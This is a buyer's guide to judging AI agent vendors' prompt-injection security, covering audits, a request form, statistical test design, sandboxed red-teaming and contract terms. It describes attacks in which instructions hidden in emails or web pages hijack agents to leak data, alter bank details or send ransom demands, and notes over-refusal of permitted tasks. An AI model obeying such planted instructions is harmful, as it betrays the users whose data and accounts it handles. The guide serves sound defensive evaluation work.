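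Both indexes assign one grade to a whole company, but a buyer runs a particular configuration. Anthropic's C+ is the highest grade in the *AI Safety Index*, but it doesn't reveal that Mythos 5 without safeguards was far easier to hijack in a browser than Sonnet 5. The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence before Anthropic released Opus 5 and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

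Governance and transparency still matter to a buyer because a company that publishes its methods and protects employees who report problems is more likely to find its mistakes and admit them. A good grade is a reason to trust a vendor's figures more, but the buyer still has to find out what those figures are.

### What certificates attest

Vendors often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes the report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, it also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so a Type 2 report is stronger evidence.

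For the company with the email agent, a SOC 2 report could show that the vendor limits which of its employees can read stored messages and removes their access when they leave. No system card covers these access risks as well. But the vendor could pass every check even if its agent forwarded confidential messages to anyone who hid the right instruction in an email. The accountants test the controls the vendor has described, so they have no reason to test for prompt injection unless one of those controls concerns it.

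An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar gap, since it covers how the vendor manages AI risk. It applies only within the scope printed on it, which may leave out a newly launched product. Auditors return for periodic checks, but a vendor can release several models between visits.

### Levels of audit

"Audited" could mean anything from a week of interviews to years of inspection. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants audits to carry a label showing how thorough they were. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as the best outside testers do now. Level 2 gives them more time, more confidential information and a view of the whole company. Levels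 3 and 4 move towards continuous checking that would catch a company trying to deceive its auditors, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels depend on methods that do not yet exist. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself, which avoids one conflict of interest, but under most current proposals developers would still choose and pay their auditors. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors are subject to professional rules and legal liability that AI auditors mostly lack.

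Assurance levels would help buyers interpret the audits that the Accord and the Illinois law will produce. They would distinguish a week-long review of one vendor's policies from a six-month audit of another vendor with access to its unreleased models. They would not show which product was safer, because a level describes only how thorough the audit was, and a thorough audit can end in a bad report. Levels would be most useful when attached to a specific claim. For example, a level 2 audit confirming that attacks on a named configuration succeeded 2% of the time within 15 attempts would give a buyer good reason to believe that figure.

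## What evidence should a buyer request before choosing a vendor?

An auditor can check an attack success rate only if the vendor has measured one. A published card may have no figure for the surface a buyer plans to use, in which case the buyer has to ask for it. In June, VentureBeat advised security teams to send its comparison grid to every vendor they are considering and to demand rates for each surface, with and without safeguards. The grid is a useful start, but it has no row for the judge, the margin of error or over-refusal, so two vendors could fill in every cell and still give figures that cannot be compared.

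### A request form

Before contacting vendors, the buyer should write down what the system will do, because that determines which surfaces matter. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), a member of the organisation's own staff describes the intended immediate and longer-term uses before the vendor answers any questions.

The buyer can then send the form below once for each surface.

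| Field | What the vendor should state | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where the agent ran and how the attack reached it | The same model can resist attacks well in a code editor and badly in a browser |
| Raw and safeguarded rates | Both, measured with the same attacks | The buyer may not receive every safeguard |
| Attempt-level and scenario-level results | Both, with the number of attempts per scenario | A persistent attacker needs only one success |
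| Attacker | People or software, fixed or adaptive, time or computing budget, and the model the attacks were developed on | A weak attacker produces a low rate |
| Judge | Who or what decided, the definition of success, and the error rate in each direction | Mistakes by the judge can outnumber real successes |
| Sample | Number of scenarios and attempts, with a confidence interval | Chance can explain a gap between two small tests |
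| Configuration and date | Model version, system prompt, thinking level, tools, safeguards and day of the test | The buyer can check the figure against its own set-up |
| Tester | Who designed, ran and paid for the test | A vendor testing itself can choose an easy test |
| Over-refusal | Share of legitimate tasks that the same system refused or blocked | A system that blocks everything is secure but useless |

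The over-refusal figure has to come from the same system as the attack figures, because a vendor can improve one at the expense of the other. In its Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports a test of its coding agent in which Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.0%. But Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.6% of permitted requests, against 99.8% for Opus 5. A buyer who asked only about malicious requests might have chosen Sonnet 5 without learning that it failed on about one permitted request in twelve.

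The form also works for tests of conduct if the buyer asks about tasks instead of attacks. The company with the email agent would ask how often the agent deleted or sent something without approval, over how many tasks, and under what instructions.

### The form filled in for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 has more detail on prompt injection than most vendors publish. The table shows how much of the form a buyer could fill in from the card for one product, Claude Cowork, when the agent uses a browser.

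| Field | Answer from the card |
|---|---|
| Surface | Browser; the model meets the attacks in screenshots or page text |
| Raw attempt-level rate | 3.70% with thinking on, 4.30% with it off |
| Safeguarded attempt-level rate | 0% with auto mode; **blank** for probes alone |
| Scenario-level result, 10 attempts each | Raw: 11 of 129 with thinking on, 15 with it off; auto mode: none |
| Attacker | Professional red-teamers; **blank** for their hours and the model they developed the attacks on |
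| Judge | A program in each environment; **blank** for its error rate |
| Sample | 129 environments and 1,290 attempts per configuration; **blank** for the confidence interval |
| Configuration | Final version of Opus 5 in Claude Cowork; **blank** for the system prompt and safeguard version |
| Date | Card dated 24 July 2026; **blank** for the day of the test |
| Tester | Anthropic; **blank** for the red-teamers' names |
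| Over-refusal | **Blank** for this set-up |

A buyer can work out some of the missing information without asking the vendor. If the 129 environments were a random sample of similar ones, 11 broken scenarios would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%. The raw results for Opus 4.8 in this card match those in its own card, so the attacks are probably the ones that red-teamers developed against the older Opus 4.7. That makes the 3.70% less reassuring, because red-teamers may not have designed any attacks for Opus 5 itself.

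The missing result for probes alone matters more, because a Cowork customer who leaves auto mode off still has the probes. Anthropic's browser test covered Opus 5 in only two setups, one without safeguards and one with auto mode on.

Anthropic reports refusals of harmless requests elsewhere in the card, but those results do not measure how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions in Cowork. If it blocked them often, staff might switch it off.

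The company with the email agent would need to request more evidence. The result closest to its use is the 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. That figure combines tool use with coding and computer use, and Anthropic measured it without added safeguards. The company would need to ask for the tool-use result alone. It would also need to ask whether any classifier would scan the messages its own mailbox tool returns, and how often attacks succeed when one does.

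### What a blank means

The buyer should treat any surface without a published rate as untested, as VentureBeat advised in June. An earlier VentureBeat article suggested counting missing data on repeated attempts against a vendor in its risk score. This penalty is better than ignoring the gap, which would rank a vendor that published nothing ahead of one that published 31.5%. But if publishing any number removes the penalty, a vendor can avoid it by running an easy test.

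A buyer that treats a blank as untested can ask again, run the test itself, or limit the agent so that a failure would do little harm. If a vendor has no prompt-injection figure for mailboxes, the buyer could let the agent draft replies but not send them. If the over-refusal figure is missing, a few weeks' trial with staff would show whether the safeguards block legitimate requests.

The vendor should give a reason for each blank: it has not run the test, it has a result but considers it confidential, another company holds the information, or the question does not apply. This makes it harder to hide a poor result by staying silent, because a vendor asked directly whether it has measured something must answer, refuse or lie in writing. If the vendor has a result and will not show it even in confidence, the buyer has good reason to suspect that the result is poor, though the buyer still has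 no evidence that the system is unsafe.

### What existing questionnaires ask

Many buyers already send vendors standard questionnaires, several of which now cover AI. Most of the questions are about policies and protections, and few call for the result of an attack.

The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, lists security controls and asks whether an organisation has each one. The alliance gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question. A vendor can answer yes or no, and a separate section asks for justification and evidence. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), the questionnaire is the last of four steps, after an organisation defines its scope, chooses its controls and puts them in place. The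 questionnaire is therefore better for checking that a protection exists than for finding out how often attackers get past it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends yearly independent assessments, with adversarial testing "where applicable", and suggests that providers track how often their models pass security tests. It also advises customers to read the provider's audit reports and request evidence of its model safety measures. A buyer could cite that advice when asking for an attack success rate, but the vendor could respond with a description of its filters instead.

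American state and local governments use the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* to ask vendors for a system's performance metrics and its current results on them. The coalition formed after vendors were reluctant to answer San José's questions about privacy and data use (City of San José, *Government AI Coalition*), and it counted more than 850 member agencies in August 2025 (GovAI Coalition, 2025). But the FactSheet has no question about adversarial testing, and its "Robustness" item covers unusual data, not attackers, so a vendor could complete the form without mentioning prompt injection.

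A buyer who asks for a number may not get one. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and found that 21 reported no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a metric but gave no figure. Other vendors gave a score without describing the data behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". An open text box makes such answers easy to give. A form with separate cells for the rate, the sample and who or what judged the answers would at least make the omissions visible.

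Universities use EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT). Version 4 has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing the assessments. One question is whether the vendor has built adversarial training or other defences against manipulation, according to a paraphrase in HECVAT Pro's unofficial guide, *ML Model Defense Mechanisms*. A vendor could answer yes whether its defences stopped 10% of attacks or 99%.

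SaltyCloud lists the question about adversarial defences under machine learning, separately from the questions for large language models. Vendors classify their own products, and the workbook then shows them the matching group, so the vendor of an email agent might never see that question. It would see other questions relevant to prompt injection, including ones about limits on what the model can access and whether a person approves sensitive actions, but SaltyCloud mentions no question that asks for an attack success rate.

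IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for buyers of AI, from defining the problem and inviting bids to evaluating products and managing the contract. A buyer following it could use the request form when evaluating products. Buyers can also attach the form to AI-CAIQ, the FactSheet or HECVAT, which already cover privacy and data handling.

### How much to request

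A buyer can request evidence in three stages and stop as soon as it has enough for the decision.

The first stage uses only public material. The buyer completes as much of the form as it can from the system card, then asks the vendor to correct mistakes and fill the gaps. This saves the vendor from copying out its own card and teaches the buyer what the card covers.

In the second stage, the buyer and vendor sign a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor shares unpublished documents. These might include an outside tester's full report, the exact configuration, or a comparison of the judge's decisions with a person's. Results for each scenario would be especially useful to the company with the email agent, since it may learn more from a few scenarios involving mailboxes than from an average over many surfaces.

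In the third stage, the buyer or an expert acting for it reads raw test logs. These show what the attacker sent and what the agent did, so a reader can check the judge's decisions. If the reader checks 100 randomly chosen attacks that the judge marked as failures and finds no missed successes, the true share of missed successes is probably below 3%. A sample of this size can expose a badly faulty judge, but it can't confirm a claimed attack success rate of 0.5%. Confirming that rate would take about 600 logs with no missed successes.

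Few purchases justify all three stages. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance prioritises systems that handle sensitive data, make decisions on their own or face the public. A tool that summarises published reports for staff does none of these, so the buyer could ask only which configuration the vendor tested, whether it tested for prompt injection, and how it announces changes. An email agent that reads confidential messages but only drafts replies calls for the full form and probably some confidential documents. If the agent can also send messages or make payments without approval, the buyer has good reason to ask for logs.

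Existing questionnaires have similar ways to reduce the work. FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), written for financial firms, lets a buyer include or exclude questions at three levels. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) describes a shorter "high risk" score and lets a university mark some items as non-negotiable. The company with the email agent could make the raw and safeguarded rates for its own surface non-negotiable and the red-teamers' names optional.

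A company buying 20 subscriptions has little bargaining power, so a large developer is unlikely to open its logs to that company, however high the risk. The company can still limit what the agent may do, or join other buyers in making the same request.

### The vendor's side

Detailed forms are expensive to answer, especially for small vendors. A shared form such as HECVAT helps because a vendor needs to complete it only once a year and can send the same answers to every university. But AI products can change several times a year, so those answers may describe an older model. After each release, vendors could update only the results and configuration and reuse the rest of the form.

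Some vendors cannot answer questions about the model underlying their product. Many of those that Kuehnert and colleagues studied had built on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it. A small firm selling an email agent can test the finished agent and describe its own system prompt, mailbox permissions and approval steps, but it cannot describe tests that Anthropic or OpenAI ran privately. The buyer should check the developer's card for answers about the model and hold the seller responsible for the rest.

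Vendors also have fair concerns about confidentiality. Test logs can contain working attacks, so a vendor may insist that an expert view them on the vendor's systems and take no copies. Vendors also told Kuehnert and colleagues that public records laws could let competitors obtain anything they wrote. A government buyer may be unable to promise the secrecy that the second and third stages require, so it should check what it can promise before asking for documents.

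Confident answers can also fare better than accurate ones on these forms. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors treated theirs as advertising. One promised to "revolutionize government operations". Another, when asked for performance results, reported how much time its product saved. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether a form was complete, so a vague answer could pass as easily as a precise one. The study covered voluntary, mostly public disclosures to local governments, and vendors may be more open in a private negotiation.

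How a buyer asks can affect how candidly a vendor answers. A privacy specialist at one agency told the researchers that a vendor had given an honest, imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha.'" Buyers can encourage such answers by telling vendors in advance that they will score the quality of the evidence separately from the result. Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 would then earn more credit as evidence than OpenAI's unexplained 0.963, although it would still be a good reason not to run Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards.

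## How can a buyer test the candidate systems itself?

A buyer can avoid many of the problems with vendors' figures by running the same test on every candidate. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for comparable success criteria, goals and conditions, and a buyer who runs the test can set all three. The buyer can also use its own tasks and settings, which no system card covers. But few companies can run as many scenarios as a large vendor or attack as skilfully as a specialist.

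NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a general four-stage method for designing such tests. The steps below apply the same idea to the company choosing an email agent.

### Permission and a safe place to test

A security test sends a vendor's service the kind of material its abuse filters are designed to detect. The vendor might suspend the account halfway through, and its terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. So the buyer should first get written permission that names the accounts, dates, systems and kinds of attack. If it buys through a cloud provider or another firm's application, it may need permission from more than one company. The contract should also give the buyer the right to repeat the test after purchase.

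Asking for permission also warns the vendor, which could then apply stronger safeguards to the test account than to ordinary ones. To reduce that risk, the buyer can agree a range of dates instead of a single day, use a normal customer account and keep its test scenarios private. A buyer running an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't need permission to test a vendor's service, but should still check the model's licence.

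The agent should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect real systems. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three kinds of isolation: limiting the tools an agent can use, stopping it from escaping onto the host machine, and controlling which outside systems it can reach. The last is especially important for an email agent. The company can connect the agent to a dummy mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them, and fill the mailbox with invented customers and contracts. If each secret contains a made-up number that appears nowhere else, a program can easily detect a leak.

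### Building the scenarios

The company should begin by listing the harms it cares about, because an average success rate for attacks can hide the worst ones. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet using attacks with five malicious goals. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rate and the potential damage varied widely between goals.

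For the email agent, the list might include leaking a confidential message, changing the bank details in a reply, hiding an urgent message and sending malicious links to contacts. The company should report a separate result for each.

The company can copy the structure of AgentDojo, the public test suite that CAISI used. Each scenario combines an ordinary task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads. The company would take the ordinary tasks from its own work, such as summarising the morning's messages or drafting a reply to a complaint. Pairing each of 50 tasks with each of four harmful instructions would make 200 scenarios.

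The test also needs attacks, and public ones may be too weak. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time against the same agent. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks using a random selection of office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had set aside, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a company's set-up.

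Testing on tasks the attackers have not practised on gives a fairer estimate of how well their attacks generalise. The buyer also has to divide the attackers' effort fairly between the candidates, because a fixed set of attacks favours any system that the attackers did not practise on.

The company should give its red team equal time with every candidate, run all the resulting attacks on all of them, and show the results by the system each attack was written for. Otherwise, one system can look less secure just because the red team wrote more attacks for it. Suppose systems A and B are equally secure, and an attack works 20% of the time on the system it was written for and 5% of the time on the other. If the red team writes every attack for A, the attacks will succeed 20% of the time on A and 5% on B. If it writes half for each, both rates will be 12.5%.

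### Running every candidate the same way

Each candidate should run in the configuration the company would use, with the same instructions, mailbox permissions and approval steps where the products allow it. The company should record the model version, thinking level and safeguards, and alternate between candidates over a few days. If it tested one in March and another in May, an update in between could affect the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature just to get steadier results, because this can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

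The buyer must also attack every candidate the same number of times. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attacker revises its attack after each response, the buyer should keep the number of revisions the same for every candidate. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole sequence of revisions as one trial, because each version depends on those before it.

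The same judge should score every candidate, but default settings can prevent this when the judge is an AI model. In UK AISI's *Inspect*, a free framework for running AI tests, one of the standard graders uses the model under test as its own judge unless the tester chooses another. A buyer who missed this would be comparing scores that the two systems had given themselves.

Because judges make mistakes, a person should check a random sample of both successes and failures without knowing which system produced them. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their attacks had not merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

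The company should also run the same tasks without attacks and count how often each system finishes the task, refuses it, or acts without approval. In the tests with attacks, it should count how often the system both resists the attacker's instruction and completes the user's task. This requires a separate check that the task was completed. For an email summary, a program could check whether all the urgent messages appear. *Cortex* does not report this combined measure for live tests because a marker in the transcript cannot prove that the agent completed the legitimate task.

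Buyers should count technical failures separately. If a system times out on 10% of attacks and the buyer records those as attacks resisted, the timeouts will inflate its security score. *PACE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that use tools, reports technical failures separately and excludes any result from its main table if more than 5% of runs failed this way.

### How many scenarios are enough?

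Attacks may sometimes succeed even if none did in a test. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper limit of about 3/n. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 with auto mode on in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the upper limit is 3/129, or about 2.3%. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a success.

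*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far such a result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a buyer thinks a system is equally likely to fail 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time. After 520 clean trials, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same trials lower it only to about 44%. A test of that size is therefore nearly useless for rare failures, though it is useful for common ones.

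Comparing two systems usually takes more trials than checking one for common failures. If their true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials needed for each system is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equal systems. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. For rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 trials per system.

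| What the buyer wants to show | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below 5%, with no success seen | 60 |
| Rate below 1%, with no success seen | 300 |
| Rate below 0.1%, with no success seen | 3,000 |
| 10% differs from 20% | About 200 per system |
| 2% differs from 10% | About 135 per system |
| 2% differs from 4% | About 1,140 per system |
| 1% differs from 2% | About 2,300 per system |

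A medium-sized test can detect large differences between models but can't reliably detect small ones. Without safeguards, attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Opus 5, both with thinking on. Chance could hardly explain a gap that large. Attacks succeeded in 9 scenarios on Sonnet 5, but if the true rates for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were 9 and 11 in 129, a tester would need nearly 4,700 scenarios per model to detect the difference reliably.

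A buyer can reduce the number of scenarios needed by comparing systems scenario by scenario. Some scenarios are hard for every system and others are easy, and a paired comparison removes much of that shared variation. Miller calls this a "free" improvement. To tell 2% from 4%, about 385 scenarios would be enough if every attack that beat the better system also beat the worse one. If the two systems failed in unrelated scenarios, the buyer would still need about 1,140.

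Comparing more candidates increases the risk of finding a difference where none exists. Three equally secure systems give three pairs to compare. If each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a false difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that corrects for this across every pair and estimates how many test items a comparison needs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead starts with one test of whether any of the models differ. With only two models, this test gives the same answer as the usual paired test.

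### Why 20 attempts are not 20 independent trials

The figures above are for independent trials, but repeated attempts in one scenario are not independent. A model that misreads a particular kind of email will probably misread it again on the next attempt.

The computer-use test in Anthropic's Opus 5 card is an extreme example, because every success came from one of the 14 scenarios. If all 2,800 attempts had been independent, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result, would have been about 0.14 percentage points. Treating each scenario as a group gives about 0.5 points, nearly as large as the measured rate of 0.54%. If Anthropic had happened to leave out that scenario, the measured rate would have been zero.

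The same mistake affects tests with no successes. Suppose the company makes 20 attempts in each of 50 unrelated scenarios and none succeeds. If it treats these as 1,000 independent trials, it gets an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate. But if attacks in a given scenario either always work or never work, the company has only 50 independent observations, and the limit is about 6%.

Scenarios can also be related to one another. The four built on the same email task are likely to give similar results, so an analyst should treat them as a group, as *PACE* does when several attacks share a task. In a reading test where many questions concerned the same passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups of questions made the standard error about three times larger.

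More attempts per scenario still help, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance. Further repetition can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in total, because the test still contains the same questions. With a limited budget, the company will usually learn more from new scenarios than from extra attempts, unless it wants to know how a persistent attacker would do.

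A buyer should also decide whether it wants to know how the systems perform on its own list of test scenarios or on the emails they will process in future. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes the two and warns that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not across the wider population they represent. Future emails matter more for a purchase, so the margin of error has to account for the fact that a different choice of scenarios could have given different results.

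### Setting a pass threshold

A success rate is acceptable or not depending on what a success would cost. For each harm, the company can estimate

expected yearly loss = exposure × success rate × damage

where exposure is the number of attacks the agent will meet in a year and damage is the average cost of one success. The total expected loss is the sum over all the harms. Exposure and success rate must use the same unit. If exposure counts individual malicious emails, the company needs an attempt-level rate. If it counts attackers who each send many emails, it needs the share of attackers who eventually succeed.

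Suppose the company expects 500 malicious emails a year, estimates that each successful one causes $4,000 in damage on average, and will accept an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The highest acceptable success rate is then 20,000 / (500 × 4,000), or 1%. A system should pass only if the upper limit of its measured rate is below 1%. Showing this would take about 300 independent trials if no attack succeeds, and about 475 if one does.

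Now suppose the company lets the agent write drafts but not send them. Some hijacked drafts will still waste time or get past a tired employee, so assume the average damage falls to $200 rather than to zero. The table shows the expected yearly loss for two candidates.

| What the agent may do | Candidate A, 2% success rate | Candidate B, 4% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Send without approval | $40,000 | $80,000 |
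| Draft only | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Both candidates fail the $20,000 limit with permission to send and pass easily without it. Switching from B to A would save $40,000 a year, but removing B's permission to send would save $76,000. These figures are invented, but many purchases will follow the same pattern, because two leading models might differ by a factor of two or three on a test, while a change in permissions can reduce the damage by much more. Removing the permission has to actually stop the agent from sending data out, however, and it may not if the agent can also browse the web.

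OpenAI tested Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. According to TechRepublic, an automated attacker got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. An ordinary minimum-price rule in the payment software would have blocked the 50-cent offer, however easily the model was fooled. TechRepublic recommends that software check every action against what the user is authorised to do.

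TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. That probability also depends on exposure, which is usually the least certain number in the formula. A company may not know how many malicious emails it receives, and a new agent could attract more. If the company in the example received 5,000 a year, its threshold for an agent that can send email would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and it would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to show that a system met it. Restricting the agent would then be cheaper than running that many trials.

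An average is also a poor guide to a loss that the company could not survive. If one successful attack could empty its bank account, the company should not give the agent access to payments, even if the expected loss looks small.

### Open tools, hired red teams and pooled tests

Inspect is a practical starting point for a company with technical staff. It comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, connects to models from over 20 providers, and can cap the messages, tokens, time and money each run uses. Add-ons listed by UK AISI include Docent, which helps people search and summarise records of an agent's actions, and Petri, an Anthropic framework that can generate scenarios for testing a model's behaviour. Inspect is easiest to use when the buyer has API access. To test a finished email application, staff might have to write software to operate it, or send the test messages by hand.

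AgentDojo provides tasks, simulated tools and attacks, and CAISI has published an extended version that works with Inspect. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in existing scenarios and adding new ones, so a buyer should allow similar time to adapt the suite. Because vendors can study a public suite, the buyer would do better to keep AgentDojo's structure and replace the contents with its own tasks and fresh attacks.

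Specialist red teams can find weaknesses that a small internal team would miss. Nasr and colleagues consider people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, but note that large-scale human testing is expensive and that testers' skill varies. The first Gray Swan contest, which tested 13 models, had $40,000 in prize money, not counting the cost of organising it. To compare vendors fairly, a company should pay for the same number of hours on each candidate and ask to keep the attacks and logs.

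A good red team can also provide more evidence per trial than a long list of weak attacks. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign failed to break a candidate, that one result would be as informative as the candidate passing about 4,400 prompts in a row on a test that unsafe systems fail 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. But results from a team that broke nearly every system, safe or unsafe, would do little to help the buyer choose. The buyer should therefore ask how often the team's methods have worked against comparable products. Few teams are likely to have exact rates, but a team that has tested only one vendor's models can't give even a rough estimate.

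Buyers with similar needs could pool their tests. If ten universities or local governments each wrote 115 unrelated scenarios, they would have 1,150, enough to tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate. They could also share the cost of a red team. GovAI Coalition members already share a vendor questionnaire and could add a common set of scenarios. However, the more organisations hold the scenarios, the more likely a vendor is to see them and train on them. Each member would also need a short test of its own configuration, since a pooled result cannot cover every mailbox and system prompt.

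Government testers such as CAISI sometimes run the same kind of comparison, but they choose which systems to include, so a company cannot wait for them to test the two products on its shortlist.

### When to repeat the test

If a company's red team finds no successful attack, the company knows only that this team failed with the time and skill it had. A determined attacker could spend months on the same agent and try methods the team did not know. The company should therefore treat the measured success rate as a minimum for skilled attackers, and set permissions on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

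The result applies only to the configuration tested, so the company should repeat the full test before any major change and run a smaller one regularly to catch changes the vendor has not announced. If the two runs being compared each used about 135 unrelated scenarios, the smaller test would usually detect a rise from 2% to 10% but would probably miss one from 2% to 4%.

The company should reuse some scenarios in every test so that it can compare results, and add new ones to keep up with attackers. It should also keep a few hidden from every vendor. If it shares a failed scenario to help a vendor fix the problem, it should stop using that scenario to compare vendors, because that vendor has now seen it.

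## Which contract terms make safety claims enforceable?

A buyer's own test shows how a system behaved during the test. Only the contract can oblige the vendor to maintain that behavior or to pay if it gets worse, and the large vendors promise almost nothing about safety results in their standard contracts.

### What the standard terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, provide the service "as is". Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign and that the agreement doesn't break its corporate rules. The customer has to judge whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. Suppose a customer chose Opus 5 because attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded only 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If the true figure were 10%, the customer would have no warranty to rely on.

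OpenAI went slightly further in the May 2025 version of its services agreement. It warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defined as any documentation it gives customers or publishes. A system card arguably fits that definition. But a card describes the results of a past test, so OpenAI could reply that it had described the test correctly and promised nothing about later attacks. OpenAI also disclaimed any guarantee that the services would meet a customer's requirements.

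Both companies cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI kept both terms in the version dated January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Suppose the company with the email agent pays $3,000 a month and loses a $500,000 contract because a hijacked agent leaks a bid. It could recover at most $36,000, and it might recover nothing under Anthropic's terms, which explicitly exclude lost contracts.

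Customers can also be liable to the vendor. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to cover its costs if an outsider sued over an application they had built on its API, and the cap did not apply to that duty. If an agent the company had built on the API leaked a client's data and the client sued OpenAI, the company would probably have to pay OpenAI's costs.

### What customers may test and publish

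The table compares the standard terms on testing, publishing and changes. Google's and Amazon's terms cover their cloud services in general, and many companies buy models through those services.

| Vendor | Testing by the customer | Publishing results | Changes to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No bypassing of guardrails to produce harmful output without authorisation | No specific clause | 30 days' notice of new terms; no set notice for a new model |
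| OpenAI, May 2025 | No bypassing of safety mitigations | No public statement about the relationship without permission | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality |
| Google Cloud | Allowed for the customer itself | Allowed with full details, if Google may test the customer's products in return | Preview features can change without notice |
| AWS | Allowed, including through others | Allowed with full details; AWS may test the customer's products in return | Reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled maintenance |

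Several of these terms restrict the tests a careful buyer would want to run. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* let a customer run benchmark tests, but the customer "may not permit a third party to" run them. A company that hired a specialist red team could be in breach unless Google agreed first. AWS allows outside testers, but a customer who runs a benchmark must give AWS everything needed to repeat it, even if the customer publishes nothing. That would reveal test scenarios the buyer had meant to keep from vendors.

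The duty to publish full details also causes difficulty for prompt injection tests, because the details include working attacks. A buyer who responsibly withheld the attacks could not publish the success rate either. The duty makes sense for speed tests, where it stops customers from publishing misleading results that nobody can check.

OpenAI's ban on bypassing safety mitigations might cover an ordinary red-team exercise. A customer who broke the ban also lost the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses, which is a good reason to get written permission before testing. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate its Usage Policy, which similarly bans customers from deliberately bypassing guardrails to produce harmful output, for example by jailbreaking, unless Anthropic has authorised it beforehand. Anthropic can also suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes its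 services are under attack.

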